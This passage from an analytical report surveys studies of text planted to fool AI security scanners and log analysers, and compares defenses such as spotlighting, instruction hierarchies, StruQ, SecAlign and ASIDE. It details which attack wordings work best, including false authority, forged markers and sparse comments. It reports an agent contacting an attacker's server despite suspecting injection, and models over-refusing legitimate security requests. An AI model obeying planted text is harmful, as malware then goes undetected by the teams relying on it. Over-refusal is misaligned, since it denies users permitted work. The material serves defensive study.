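Published tests of planted text on security tasks report results ranging from no measurable effect to success in more than 80 percent of attempts. The effect itself varies with the model, the task and the wording, but researchers also measured different things. Some measured how many malicious files a model still detected, others how often an attacker achieved any of several goals, and others how often the model was wrong for any reason.

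### One model's drop from 90 to 67 percent

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the test that most resembles the photograph script's mail filter. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its own network and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026, its researchers found a script containing thousands of repetitive lines, in several languages, addressed to AI. The lines did nothing in the program, and the researchers wanted to know whether such lines worked on AI.

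A small early test on short code snippets suggested that false safety notices mostly backfired. For the larger test, published in April, Cloudflare's researchers took 100 whole scripts that they had confirmed as malicious or abusive and scattered varying numbers of these notices through the code as comments. They then asked seven models for verdicts, making 18,400 calls in total. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but describes four as cheaper and faster and three as flagship models.

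One of the cheaper models detected 90 percent of the scripts in their original form and 67 percent after the researchers added a modest number of comments. The scripts were otherwise the same, so the comparison is fairly clean, and with about 100 scripts a drop of 23 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. But this was the most vulnerable of the seven models, so its drop is the worst case in this test rather than a typical result.

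Heavy repetition often had the opposite effect. With 1,000 comments in each script, another of the cheaper models detected 91 percent, and one flagship model's detection rate rose from 67 to 76 percent. Repeated claims that a file is harmless give a model good reason to suspect it. In Check Point's trial of Skynet, the model similarly listed the attempted prompt injection among its findings about the file. But a third cheaper model detected fewer scripts with comments than without them, and the number of comments made almost no difference.

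Some of the added suspicion had little to do with the code. One model's detection rate rose by 14 percentage points when the comments were in Russian. This counted as an improvement because all 100 scripts were malicious, but the test didn't measure how often the model would flag a harmless script by a Russian-speaking programmer.

### Sparse comments or large files?

Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of each file the comments took up. When comments made up less than 1 percent of a file, the models detected an average of 53.3 percent of the scripts, compared with 67.3 percent for scripts without planted comments. When comments made up more than 25 percent, detection reached 99 percent. Cloudflare concludes that sparse comments work best because they influence the model without leading it to treat the file as suspicious.

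File size could explain much of this pattern. The same number of comments takes up a smaller share of a large file, so large files are probably overrepresented in the sparse group. With or without added comments, the models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 percent of those over 3 megabytes.

File size alone could explain the drop in detection. Suppose the models detect every small script and 15 percent of very large ones, and planted comments have no effect. If 38.5 percent of all the scripts are very large, the models detect 67.3 percent overall, which matches the baseline. If 55 percent of the scripts in the sparse group are very large, detection there falls to about 53.3 percent, which is Cloudflare's figure. File size could also explain the 99 percent result, because comments can fill a quarter of a file most easily when the file is small, and the models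 detected nearly all small files without planted comments.

Real scripts don't fall neatly into two sizes, and the comments may well account for some of the difference. Cloudflare would have to compare scripts of similar size to find out how much. Its breakdown by size gives mixed evidence, since a moderate number of comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points in one size group. File size doesn't explain the drop from 90 to 67 percent, because that comparison used the same scripts with and without comments.

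Truncation may explain some of the poor results on large files. The models could accept between 376 kilobytes and 2.8 megabytes of text, so none could read a script of more than 3 megabytes in full, and the researchers shortened 47 scripts to make them fit. If they removed the malicious lines, a model that answered "benign" was right about the text it received. But Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries surrounded it.

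### What this means for 10,000 files

Suppose 100 of the files a company scans are malicious. A model that detects 90 percent of malicious files misses 10 of them. If all 100 carry planted text and detection falls to 67 percent, the model misses 33.

Most malware probably carries no text for AI, so a more realistic calculation includes q, the share of malicious files that do:

missed files = 100 × [(1 − q) × 0.10 + q × 0.33]

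If a tenth of the malicious files carry planted text, the model misses 9 of the 90 ordinary ones and about 3 of the other 10, for a total of about 12. Planted text adds only two or three missed files out of 10,000, which the company might never notice in its overall statistics. But for an attacker who uses it, the chance of getting past the scanner more than triples, from 10 to 33 percent.

The calculation leaves out the 9,900 harmless files. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of them, analysts have to examine 99 false alarms, about as many as there are malicious files. A scanner could reach 100 percent detection by flagging everything, so a detection rate measured only on malicious files can't show whether a scanner is usable.

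### Planted text in logs

A log is a running record of events such as web requests and login attempts. Attackers can add text to it without anyone opening a file, because the server stores the address they request or the username they try.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 48 combinations of four kinds of planted text, four model setups and three tasks. For each combination, they gave the model 200 synthetic log entries, with planted text added to the 120 malicious ones.

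Open orders told the model to disregard its instructions. False authority was a claim to speak for someone senior on the security team. Forged markers imitated the end of the log entry and a verdict after it, so they are a kind of forged tool message. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage of the 120 malicious entries.

| Task | Planted text | Plain prompt | Labeled fields | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed answers |
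|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Open order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Classify | Forged markers | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summarize | Open order | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summarize | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summarize | Forged markers | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommend a response | Open order | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Recommend a response | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
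| Recommend a response | Forged markers | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

The fourth kind of planted text, instructions made to look encoded, failed in every combination. This provides a rough baseline, because if GPT-4o-mini had often misjudged these entries on its own, some of those attempts would have counted as successes.

The 96 percent for summaries and the 17 percent for classification don't measure the same thing. In classification, the planted text succeeds only if the model labels a malicious entry benign. In summaries, it also succeeds if the model omits the attack or accepts the planted instruction. Pandey and Bhujang report that the forged markers produced no explicit benign labels in the summaries, and they warn that software searching for such labels would miss nearly every success. However, the one summary they quote does call its entry benign, so the count of zero may depend on how strictly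 they matched labels.

One defense, labeling each field and warning the model that the contents were untrusted, cut the success rate of false authority in classification from 68 to 15 percent but made no difference to forged markers. When the model was also restricted to a fixed set of answers, the rate for false authority rose back to 33 percent. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a choice between two answers pushed more decisions towards "benign", though their example has three options, including "suspicious". Restricting the form of the answer doesn't stop planted text from influencing which answer the model picks.

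Across all tasks and the four kinds of text, average attack success fell from 26.6 percent with a plain prompt to 11.8 percent with labels and fixed answers. These averages include many attempts that rarely worked. For false authority and forged markers alone, the averages in the table are 50.5 percent with a plain prompt and 23.5 percent with fixed answers. If an attacker has stopped using open orders, a defender should expect rates closer to the second pair.

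### A 90.4 percent reduction from what?

Attack success rates were much higher in another log study. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average and up to 88.2 percent. When the researchers split planted text across several entries to get past filters that examine one entry at a time, the attacks succeeded 76.4 percent of the time.

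These attacks had four aims: to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Only concealment directly corresponds to a missed threat, so the 83.4 percent figure doesn't measure the share of intrusions a security team would miss.

The researchers then combined input filters, stricter instructions and checks on the output. They report a 90.4 percent reduction in attacks and a "residual vulnerability" of 8.4 percent. The reduction must be relative, since nobody can subtract 90.4 percentage points from a success rate of at most 88.2 percent. Both figures fit a starting point of about 87.5 percent:

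87.5% × (1 − 0.904) = 8.4%

On this reading, about 8 in 100 attempts still succeeded against the combined defenses. The strongest set-up in *Poisoning the Watchtower* left a similar 11.8 percent, but its relative reduction was only 56 percent, compared with 90 percent for the combined defenses. The reductions differ mostly because the two studies had different attack success rates before any defense was added. A relative reduction makes a defense look better when the undefended system was worse, and a security team can't tell from it alone how many attacks will get through.

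Keyword filters can also remove evidence needed for the analysis, and success rates may not reflect this loss. *SecureCAI* (2026), a study of security assistants, found that input filtering reduced performance on legitimate work by an average of 15 percent because it removed real traces of attacks that resembled planted instructions.

### Mistakes the model would have made anyway

A model that misjudges an attacked case might have made the same mistake without the planted text. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) is unusual in measuring this. It compares four models' severity ratings for alerts in 64 attacked cases with their ratings for the same evidence without the attack.

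Claude Opus 4.5 gave the wrong level in 53.1 percent of the attacked cases, but it was right on the clean evidence and wrong on the poisoned evidence in only 21.9 percent of the pairs. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was wrong in 26.6 percent of the attacked cases and went from right to wrong in 25 percent of the pairs. Claude looks twice as vulnerable by total errors, but Qwen does slightly worse on errors that appeared only under attack.

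Even the paired figure is only an estimate of what the attack caused. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some pairs will change from right to wrong without any effect from the attack. The two measures may also cover slightly different cases. In one defended set-up, Qwen's paired figure is higher than its total error rate, which would be impossible if the cases were identical. Severity is also a stricter test than a simple verdict, because a model that rates a critical alert as "high" has failed even though it didn't call the alert benign.

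Removing text that looked like an instruction made all four models worse at this task. Claude's error rate rose from 53.1 to 73.4 percent, probably because the filter removed context that the model needed. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares got error rates between 4.7 and 12.5 percent from a system that also applied fixed rules to the model's answer. One rule forces the level to "critical" if the evidence shows abuse of a privileged account. Such rules protect well against dangers their writers foresaw, and the test cases mostly involved dangers of that kind.

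### The success rates side by side

In the Talos survey, Fetterman reports that the best techniques produced an outcome favoring the attacker in 35 percent of test runs. Such outcomes could include unfinished analyses as well as benign verdicts, and the figure does not mean that detection fell by 35 points. Fetterman describes the impact of planted text in general as inconsistent.

The table sets this figure beside the others, all from models without special defenses apart from Talos's, whose set-up may differ.

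| Source | What counts as a success for the attacker | Percentage of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, most vulnerable model | The model misses a malicious script | 100 malicious scripts | Up from 10% to 33% |
| Fetterman | The outcome moves in the attacker's favor | Test runs with the best techniques | About 35% |
| Pandey and Bhujang, false authority | The model labels a malicious entry benign | 120 malicious log entries | 68% |
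| Pandey and Bhujang, forged markers | A summary omits the attack or treats it as harmless | 120 malicious log entries | 96% |
| Karanjai and colleagues | The attacker achieves one of four aims | Attacks, averaged over three models | 83.4% |
| Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, Claude Opus 4.5 | A correct severity level becomes wrong | Pairs of clean and attacked cases | 21.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, false account | A "malicious" verdict becomes "benign" | 35 "malicious" verdicts | 86% |

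An average of these rows would be meaningless. The Cloudflare and Talos rows are the closest to a malware scanner in use, and their figures are well below the highest ones from the log studies.

### Why the results differ

The effect of planted text depends heavily on its wording, as two studies of code review illustrate. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, added comments to vulnerable code, including claims that a security team had already approved it. The comments had no statistically significant effect on detection in more than 9,000 trials with eight models. In *ALIBI*, however, a coherent false account changed 30 of 35 verdicts.

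A comment that only claims the code was approved doesn't explain the flaw a model sees in it. Choi and colleagues instead tailored their comments to the particular code and adapted them to the detector. In one detector they targeted, the model plays several parts in a debate. As the security researcher, it correctly noticed that the code used a value without checking that it existed. As the code's author, it then cited the planted comment, which claimed that another component guaranteed the value, and the review board accepted this as a reason to dismiss the vulnerability.

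Whether the model can check a claim also matters. In an experiment on seized computers, described in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a disk containing two photographs of rhinoceroses. A planted note, written as if by an image classifier, stated that the animals were triceratopses and told the reader to discard the earlier label. When asked whether the disk contained pictures classified as rhinoceroses, the agent answered no and cited the note.

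The agent could read text from the disk but couldn't open the photographs. When the researchers gave it a tool for viewing them, the same model pointed out that the note contradicted them. This fix worked for only one of the two models they tried. Each demonstration was a single run, so the results don't give a success rate, but they do show that a weak lie can work when the pipeline withholds part of the evidence from the model.

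Larger models fell for these notes less often. In another demonstration, a planted note told the agent to contact an outside server before reporting its results. The model considered that the note might be an attack but contacted the server anyway.

In many other runs the agent never opened the planted note, so the note had no effect. Laboratory tests usually skip this obstacle by giving the text directly to the model. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the DEF CON security conference, tests which fields in a real company's log system survive storage and reach an agent.

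The age of the model further complicates any comparison. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier published results and compared its predictions with GPT-4o-mini's behavior. The simulator predicted that open orders would suppress 92 percent of malicious entries under a plain prompt, but they suppressed none, presumably because developers had by then trained the model against that familiar wording. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model too, so its 68 percent for false authority could be just as poor a guide to current models. The newer models in *StateFence* still made errors under attack, which at least suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared.

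### Refusals and unusable answers

A test that records only right and wrong answers can hide refusals and malformed output. At the heaviest levels of repetition in Cloudflare's study, two flagship models returned garbled text or refused instead of answering in the required format. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its analysis by comment share, so the 99 percent detection rate for heavily commented files covers only usable answers, and those files are the most likely to have produced unusable ones.

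Suppose a scanner examines 100 malicious files. It labels 60 malicious and 20 benign, and it refuses or gives a malformed answer for the other 20.

| How the pipeline or researcher treats the 20 unusable answers | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| Lets the files through as clean | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Holds the files for further checks | 80 of 100, or 80% |

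The model behaved identically in all three cases. A fair report would give the three counts separately so that each security team can work out the consequences for its own pipeline. If the pipeline fails closed, the last row applies, but someone has to examine the 20 files.

Success measures borrowed from research on other kinds of attack can make this worse. Breitinger and colleagues mention that InjecAgent, which tests planted instructions in tool results, includes a success rate that excludes incoherent output. This makes sense when the attacker wants an agent to call a particular tool, because a garbled answer means the attack failed. But a garbled answer may be a success for an attacker who wants to prevent a scan.

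Planted evidence can also waste an agent's time without changing its final answer. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) placed false clues, such as decoy pages and fake results, in hacking exercises for AI agents. Agents that still solved an exercise typically took 20 more turns and wrote about 2,000 more tokens of reasoning. The share of earlier successes lost ranged from none to all, depending on the model and the exercise. A security team that measures only final verdicts would miss the extra work, which could matter if its pipeline has a time limit.

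### No rate for forged reasoning

None of the studies here that describe their planted text in detail separates the effect of forged reasoning from that of open orders. Pandey and Bhujang come closest by separating open orders from two kinds of disguise. In their classification tests under a plain prompt, the success rates were 0 percent for open orders, 17 percent for forged markers and 68 percent for false authority. This is good evidence that a false source can succeed where an open order fails, but the texts also differ in other ways, and none of them imitates a model's chain of thought.

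The other experiments mix things that a test of forged reasoning would need to separate. The notices in Cloudflare's study both address AI openly and make claims about safety. The note about the triceratopses combines a false source, a false statement and an order, so its success can't show which of the three affected the model.

There is therefore no measured rate at which forged reasoning changes a malware verdict, and no reliable way to convert Ye and colleagues' web page results into a number of missed files.

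## Can a model learn to tell instructions from data?

Many defenses against planted text are meant to give a language model the boundary between instructions and data that a database has. Some change how software marks text from outside, and others change the model's training or internal workings. To judge these defenses, researchers need to measure how well a model keeps the two apart.

### A score for separation

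Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data. An ideal model carries out a command in the first input but only processes the same command as text in the second. To see how close a model comes, they take a task s, some data d and a short extra command x, called a probe, and compare the model's responses with the probe in each position:

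sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

The plus sign joins two texts, D measures how much the two sets of likely responses differ, and E is the average over many tasks, pieces of data and probes. A model that merged its two inputs would respond the same way in both cases and score 0.

In one example, the task is to classify a sentence about an unpopular product as positive, negative or neutral, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. A model that answers the probe will write "murder", a word that would almost never appear in an analysis of the sentence's tone. Every probe has an answer word like this, so ordinary software can score the responses.

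The practical version of the score counts only the probes that a model answers when they are in the instruction. The score is the share of these that it leaves unanswered when they are in the data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instruction and 60 of those 80 in the data. Its separation score is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. Its utility, the share of all probes it answers when they are in the instruction, is 80 percent.

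Zverev and colleagues tested nine models on SEP, their collection of 9,160 such cases. They put the task in the system message and the data in the user message, then tried to improve the results with better-worded prompts and with fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The table shows results for five of the models, and each cell lists separation, then utility.

| Model | Unmodified | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
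|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |

Fine-tuning produced high separation but often greatly reduced utility. Llama-2 stopped answering most probes even when they were legitimate instructions. Gemma-2B had the best score of the unmodified models partly because it was weak. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once and so neglect the probe, which can make a low-utility model look safer than it is.

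GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent with the best prompt, though it may have had an advantage because it helped write the test cases. Even at that score, it carried out a command that it had been instructed to treat as data in roughly 400 cases.

The score measures only whether a model obeys commands. The photograph script's comment about a company backup server contains no command, so a model could score 100 percent and still treat the comment as true.

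### Marking the untrusted text

The easiest defenses change the text the model receives without changing the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several. The simplest, delimiting, puts markers around the outside text, but an attacker can defeat it by imitating the closing marker.

Datamarking makes this harder by inserting a special token throughout the text. In the photograph script, the token might appear between all the words, and the system message would explain what it means. If the script's author forged an ending, the words after it would still have the token between them.

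Google used a version of spotlighting to protect its Gemini model, inserting tokens every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of an email. But *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to a side effect: the inserted tokens break up the words of the planted command, so the model is less likely to respond to it. The model may therefore have learned little about where the text came from.

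Google found that inserting the tokens mostly preserved the quality of email summaries, but a malware scanner analyzing code needs the exact names, addresses and strings in a file. Breaking them up could hide the evidence along with the planted text.

Zverev and colleagues tried prompts similar to those used in spotlighting. The prompts raised average separation from 37.5 to 52.6 percent across the seven models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but had no effect on one of the seven.

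### Training a ranking of instructions

A developer can also train a model to follow the ranking of roles. *The Instruction Hierarchy* introduced this approach in April 2024 with a comparison to operating systems, which give some programs more privileges than others. A model without such a ranking is like a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine.

The original instruction hierarchy ranked the system message above the user and the user above tool output. Its creators trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between these three levels, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). That paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalizes violations of levels near the top more heavily. OpenAI used hierarchy training in GPT-4o mini.

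That model did better than five others in *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), but the results were still discouraging. The researchers gave each model a simple writing task with two incompatible requirements. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. A program checked which requirement the response met. When given only one requirement, the models met it 74.8 to 90.8 percent of the time. When two conflicted, GPT-4o mini followed the higher-ranking one in 45.8 percent of responses on average, and the lowest-scoring model, from the Qwen family, did so in 9.6 percent.

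Some of the other responses met neither requirement, so they don't all count as obeying the lower-ranking message. A user who asks for a short blog post is also not an attacker, and a model has good reason to take the request seriously. Still, the conflicts were plain, and the models rarely mentioned them. The models also favored certain requirements regardless of which message contained them. Roles are therefore a weak basis for security, since they didn't reliably settle even simple conflicts such as the length of a blog post.

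In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported much better results in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). They trained GPT-5-Mini against an opponent model that had no safety restrictions. Each training task had a fixed high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. The opponent wrote a message to fill the space, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it a limited number of times. GPT-5-Mini then responded to the final version and received a reward if it followed the high-ranking instruction.

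The researchers tried to keep the model from earning rewards in the wrong way. The tasks were easy apart from the conflict, so a failure would come from the conflict rather than a lack of ability. Short programs scored the responses, because a model can learn to fool a model that judges it. Some tasks contained requests that looked forbidden but were allowed, such as a request for a password that the instructions described as not confidential. A model that had only learned to refuse whenever it saw a password would fail these.

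Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. When people attacked the model and adapted to its responses, robustness rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, which cut the failure rate by about two-thirds. The model also became more robust to fake system messages, which it had not seen in training. The training modestly reduced the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat, from 71 to 66 percent, and a measure of users' preferences, from 0.46 to 0.40.

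### What a ranking permits

Guo and colleagues also state exactly what the hierarchy requires. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If role i allows the set of responses Cᵢ, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any response in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model therefore follows a lower-ranking instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. This works well when a model has been instructed to keep a PIN secret, but less well for a scanner whose scaffold asks for one of three verdicts. If a comment in the photograph script asks for "benign", that answer is one of the three, so the two requests don't conflict and the rule, read literally, requires the model to comply.

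The attacker's request conflicts with the scaffold's instructions only if they rule out every verdict except the correct one, and the model hasn't yet worked out which verdict is correct. OpenAI's *Model Spec* avoids this problem by giving tool messages no authority, even when they don't conflict with any higher-level instruction. A scanner needs this stricter rule, and tests built around conflicting instructions don't measure how well a model follows it.

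Hierarchy training also makes correct role labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to give privileged roles more influence will also give more influence to text that software puts in a privileged role by mistake. This is one reason imitated role tags can be so effective when software converts them into real ones. Better training can't compensate for software that labels the attacker's text as the user's.

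### Separate channels

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the same flaw in early payphones. When a caller hung up, the phone sent a tone down the same line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone, and callers used it to make free calls. Telephone companies fixed the flaw by moving the signals to a separate channel that callers' sounds could not reach.

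StruQ, from February 2024, tries to teach language models to tell instructions from data. An application passes its instruction and data to a front end, which separates them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The researchers train a model to read this format. Some training examples contain an extra instruction in the data, and the correct response ignores it.

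Handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2 percent of the time against StruQ, but automated attacks succeeded more often. On a Llama model, StruQ cut the success rate from 97 to 9 percent for an attack in which a language model repeatedly revised the planted text, but only from 97 to 58 percent for one that used the target model's weights to search for effective text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that StruQ isn't fully secure.

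The comparison with telephones is also limited because StruQ's front end joins the two channels into a single sequence for the model. An attacker can't write the reserved markers, but whether the model follows them depends on its training.

### Teaching the model which answer to avoid

The weakness to automated attacks may come from what StruQ's training leaves out. For an input x that contains a planted instruction, let y₊ be the response to the real instruction and y₋ the response to the planted one. StruQ minimizes

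−log P(y₊ | x)

which makes the right response more likely. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this would be enough for a program choosing between two labels, since raising the probability of one lowers the other. A language model has a vast number of possible responses. Training can raise the probability of y₊ at the expense of harmless alternatives and leave y₋ almost as likely as before.

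SecAlign, from October 2024, shows the model an input x containing an injected instruction, along with a response y₊ to the real instruction and a response y₋ to the injected one. It trains the model to prefer y₊ by raising the ratio of P(y₊ | x) to P(y₋ | x) above its starting value. Developers already use this method, called preference optimization, to teach models which answers people like. Here, no person has to judge the examples, because the right response is always the one to the real instruction.

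Chen and colleagues trained on only two simple kinds of planted instruction and tested on others. Handwritten attacks never succeeded, and the success rates of automated attacks mostly stayed below 10 percent, less than a quarter of the rates against StruQ. Chen and colleagues later used an improved version of the method to build Meta-SecAlign, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. *Heads of Security* (October 2026) still used Meta-SecAlign as the strongest existing defense to compare against.

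A later paper, *May I have your Attention?* (2025), presents attacks based on the internal workings of models fine-tuned this way and reports that these attacks broke the models' defenses.

### A different representation for data

StruQ and SecAlign put markers around the data but leave the data's own tokens unchanged. A word in the photograph script's comment enters the model in the same form as that word in the analyst's question, so the model has to distinguish the two by the surrounding tokens.

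Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the words themselves. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data. It takes the numbers two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The pair (3, 1), for example, becomes (−1, 3). Every data token gets the same rotation, so the distances and angles between data tokens don't change, and the model can reuse most of what it learned about them in training. The software selects which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from. An attacker can't undo the rotation by writing a marker, since the marker would be rotated too.

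The researchers fine-tuned several models with ASIDE on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that contained no attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions of the same models with special markers and a prompt explaining which text was data. The ASIDE models' separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher, mostly with little change in utility. This gain is better evidence that the models learned to separate instructions from data than a gain from training on attacks would be, because these models had no attacks to memorize.

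The protection was partial, however. Averaged across models, the attack success rate on a set of coding questions fell from 15.3 to 8.8 percent. On two sets of StruQ's attacks, it fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent and from 45 to 36 percent. So the rotation helps a model distinguish data from instructions, but the model can still act on an instruction that it could have recognized as data.

Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges with two kinds of text. An analysis agent also writes its own text, and if it restates a planted claim in its notes, the software would have to decide whether the notes count as data. Rotating the notes might protect later steps, but the model also needs to act on its own reasoning.

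In a related approach, *Heads of Security* changes how much attention the model pays to each token according to how much the system trusts that token. *Origin Is All You Need* (September 2026) also adjusts attention, according to where each token came from. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its method reduced the success of two attacks by more than a factor of ten, even though both attacks had access to the model's weights.

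### Blocked orders and accepted criteria

Most of these results concern planted instructions, but context poisoning often works through false information. *Reasoning Hijacking* (January 2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign against both. Success rates were often only around 10 percent for planted text that gave the model a new task, but often around 50 percent for text that kept the task and supplied a false standard for deciding it.

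SecAlign's choice of examples helps explain the gap. In every pair, the good response does the user's task and the bad one does the attacker's. A response that does the user's task on false grounds fits neither description, but it looks like the good one. For example, a model that accepts a bogus test for whether a script is harmless, and then calls the photograph script benign, has still answered the analyst's question.

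A developer could add pairs in which both responses give a verdict and only one is correct. But a model trained on these pairs might learn to distrust all comments, including the honest note about the camera's clock. It needs to learn to check a claim against the code and to withhold judgment when it can't. No rotation or marker can supply that skill, which is more a matter of analysis than of telling two kinds of text apart.

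### Do models learn the boundary?

Ye and colleagues suspect that models mostly memorize attacks. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found another problem when they trained models to distinguish system text from user text in a simplified setting. The models often relied on two shortcuts, the type of task and how close the text was to the beginning of the context.

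Both shortcuts work as long as new inputs resemble the training examples. If the genuine instruction always comes first, a model that follows whatever comes first will score perfectly without learning anything about roles. More varied examples helped somewhat, but Wang and colleagues describe this as patching one shortcut after another. They had more success when they changed the position numbers a model receives with its tokens so that the numbers consistently marked the boundary between roles.

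The best-known evidence against these defenses is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested attacks on twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking, including spotlighting, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the twelve, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded on every case in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69 percent.

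The original tests used fixed collections of attacks, or general-purpose search methods with a small budget. Researchers also use SEP with fixed attacks. *SecOPD* (2026), for instance, turns each SEP case into six attacks that vary the form and position of the planted text but don't respond to the defense.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in many cases, detailed feedback. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Chen and colleagues had earlier noted that real attackers typically lack full access to the model. The malware described so far is consistent with this, since much of its planted text consists of undisguised commands. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks but insist that they are limited.

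How much a partial defense helps depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 percent, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts will produce at least one success 87 percent of the time. An attacker who sends one file to a company and never learns the verdict gets only one attempt, while one who can run the same model privately can make many, although the company's scaffold may still be unfamiliar.

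The search also has to succeed only once, because other attackers can copy the result. Malware authors copied FRUITSHELL's comment without any public evidence that it worked, and they would have more reason to copy one that did. Making the search harder therefore does less to deter later attackers. The argument that difficulty deters attackers is sound for the crude text found so far, but it becomes weaker if somebody starts sharing text tested against popular models.

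Training against an adaptive opponent is a reasonable response. Nasr and colleagues write that it is the only kind of training on attacks that has produced meaningful robustness in image recognition. *IH-Challenge*, which Nasr also worked on, uses this kind of training. Its 88.2 percent score against human attackers suggests that the training helps, but failing about one time in eight would be a lot for a scanner that faces persistent attackers.

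More of the newer studies include adaptive tests, but the tests vary in strength. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests six adaptive methods on 40 cases chosen separately for each model, and fixed attacks on 420 cases. *Origin Is All You Need* uses two existing search methods that optimize the attack text against the defended model, which makes the test much harder than a fixed collection of attacks. But Nasr and colleagues criticize applying a general method to a new defense without redesigning it, so a tenfold reduction in this test may not hold against an attacker who studies the defense first.

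### Results for current models

AI companies report that their newer models resist prompt injection better. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists it better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new test.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content, which is how a suspicious file reaches a model.

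Companies usually test this kind of attack on agents. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 covers prompt injection in agentic systems in its chapter on agentic safety, according to an outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In most tests of agents, an attack counts as successful only if the model does something the user never asked for. A good score is therefore a reason to expect that explicit planted instructions will fail, but it doesn't measure how often the model misjudges malicious files.

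A security team also needs more than resistance to injection, because some planted text is meant to make the model refuse. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 rejected malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Fewer needless refusals matter more to a scanner, because it has to read hostile files.

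## How can a pipeline keep planted text from deciding the result?

Better training and marking make planted text less likely to fool a model, but they don't rule it out. Some designers therefore assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and try to limit the consequences. Most of their designs are for assistants that act for a user, such as by sending email. These designs can protect those actions well, but a malware verdict is harder to protect because it has to be based on the hostile file.

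### A model that plans and a model that reads

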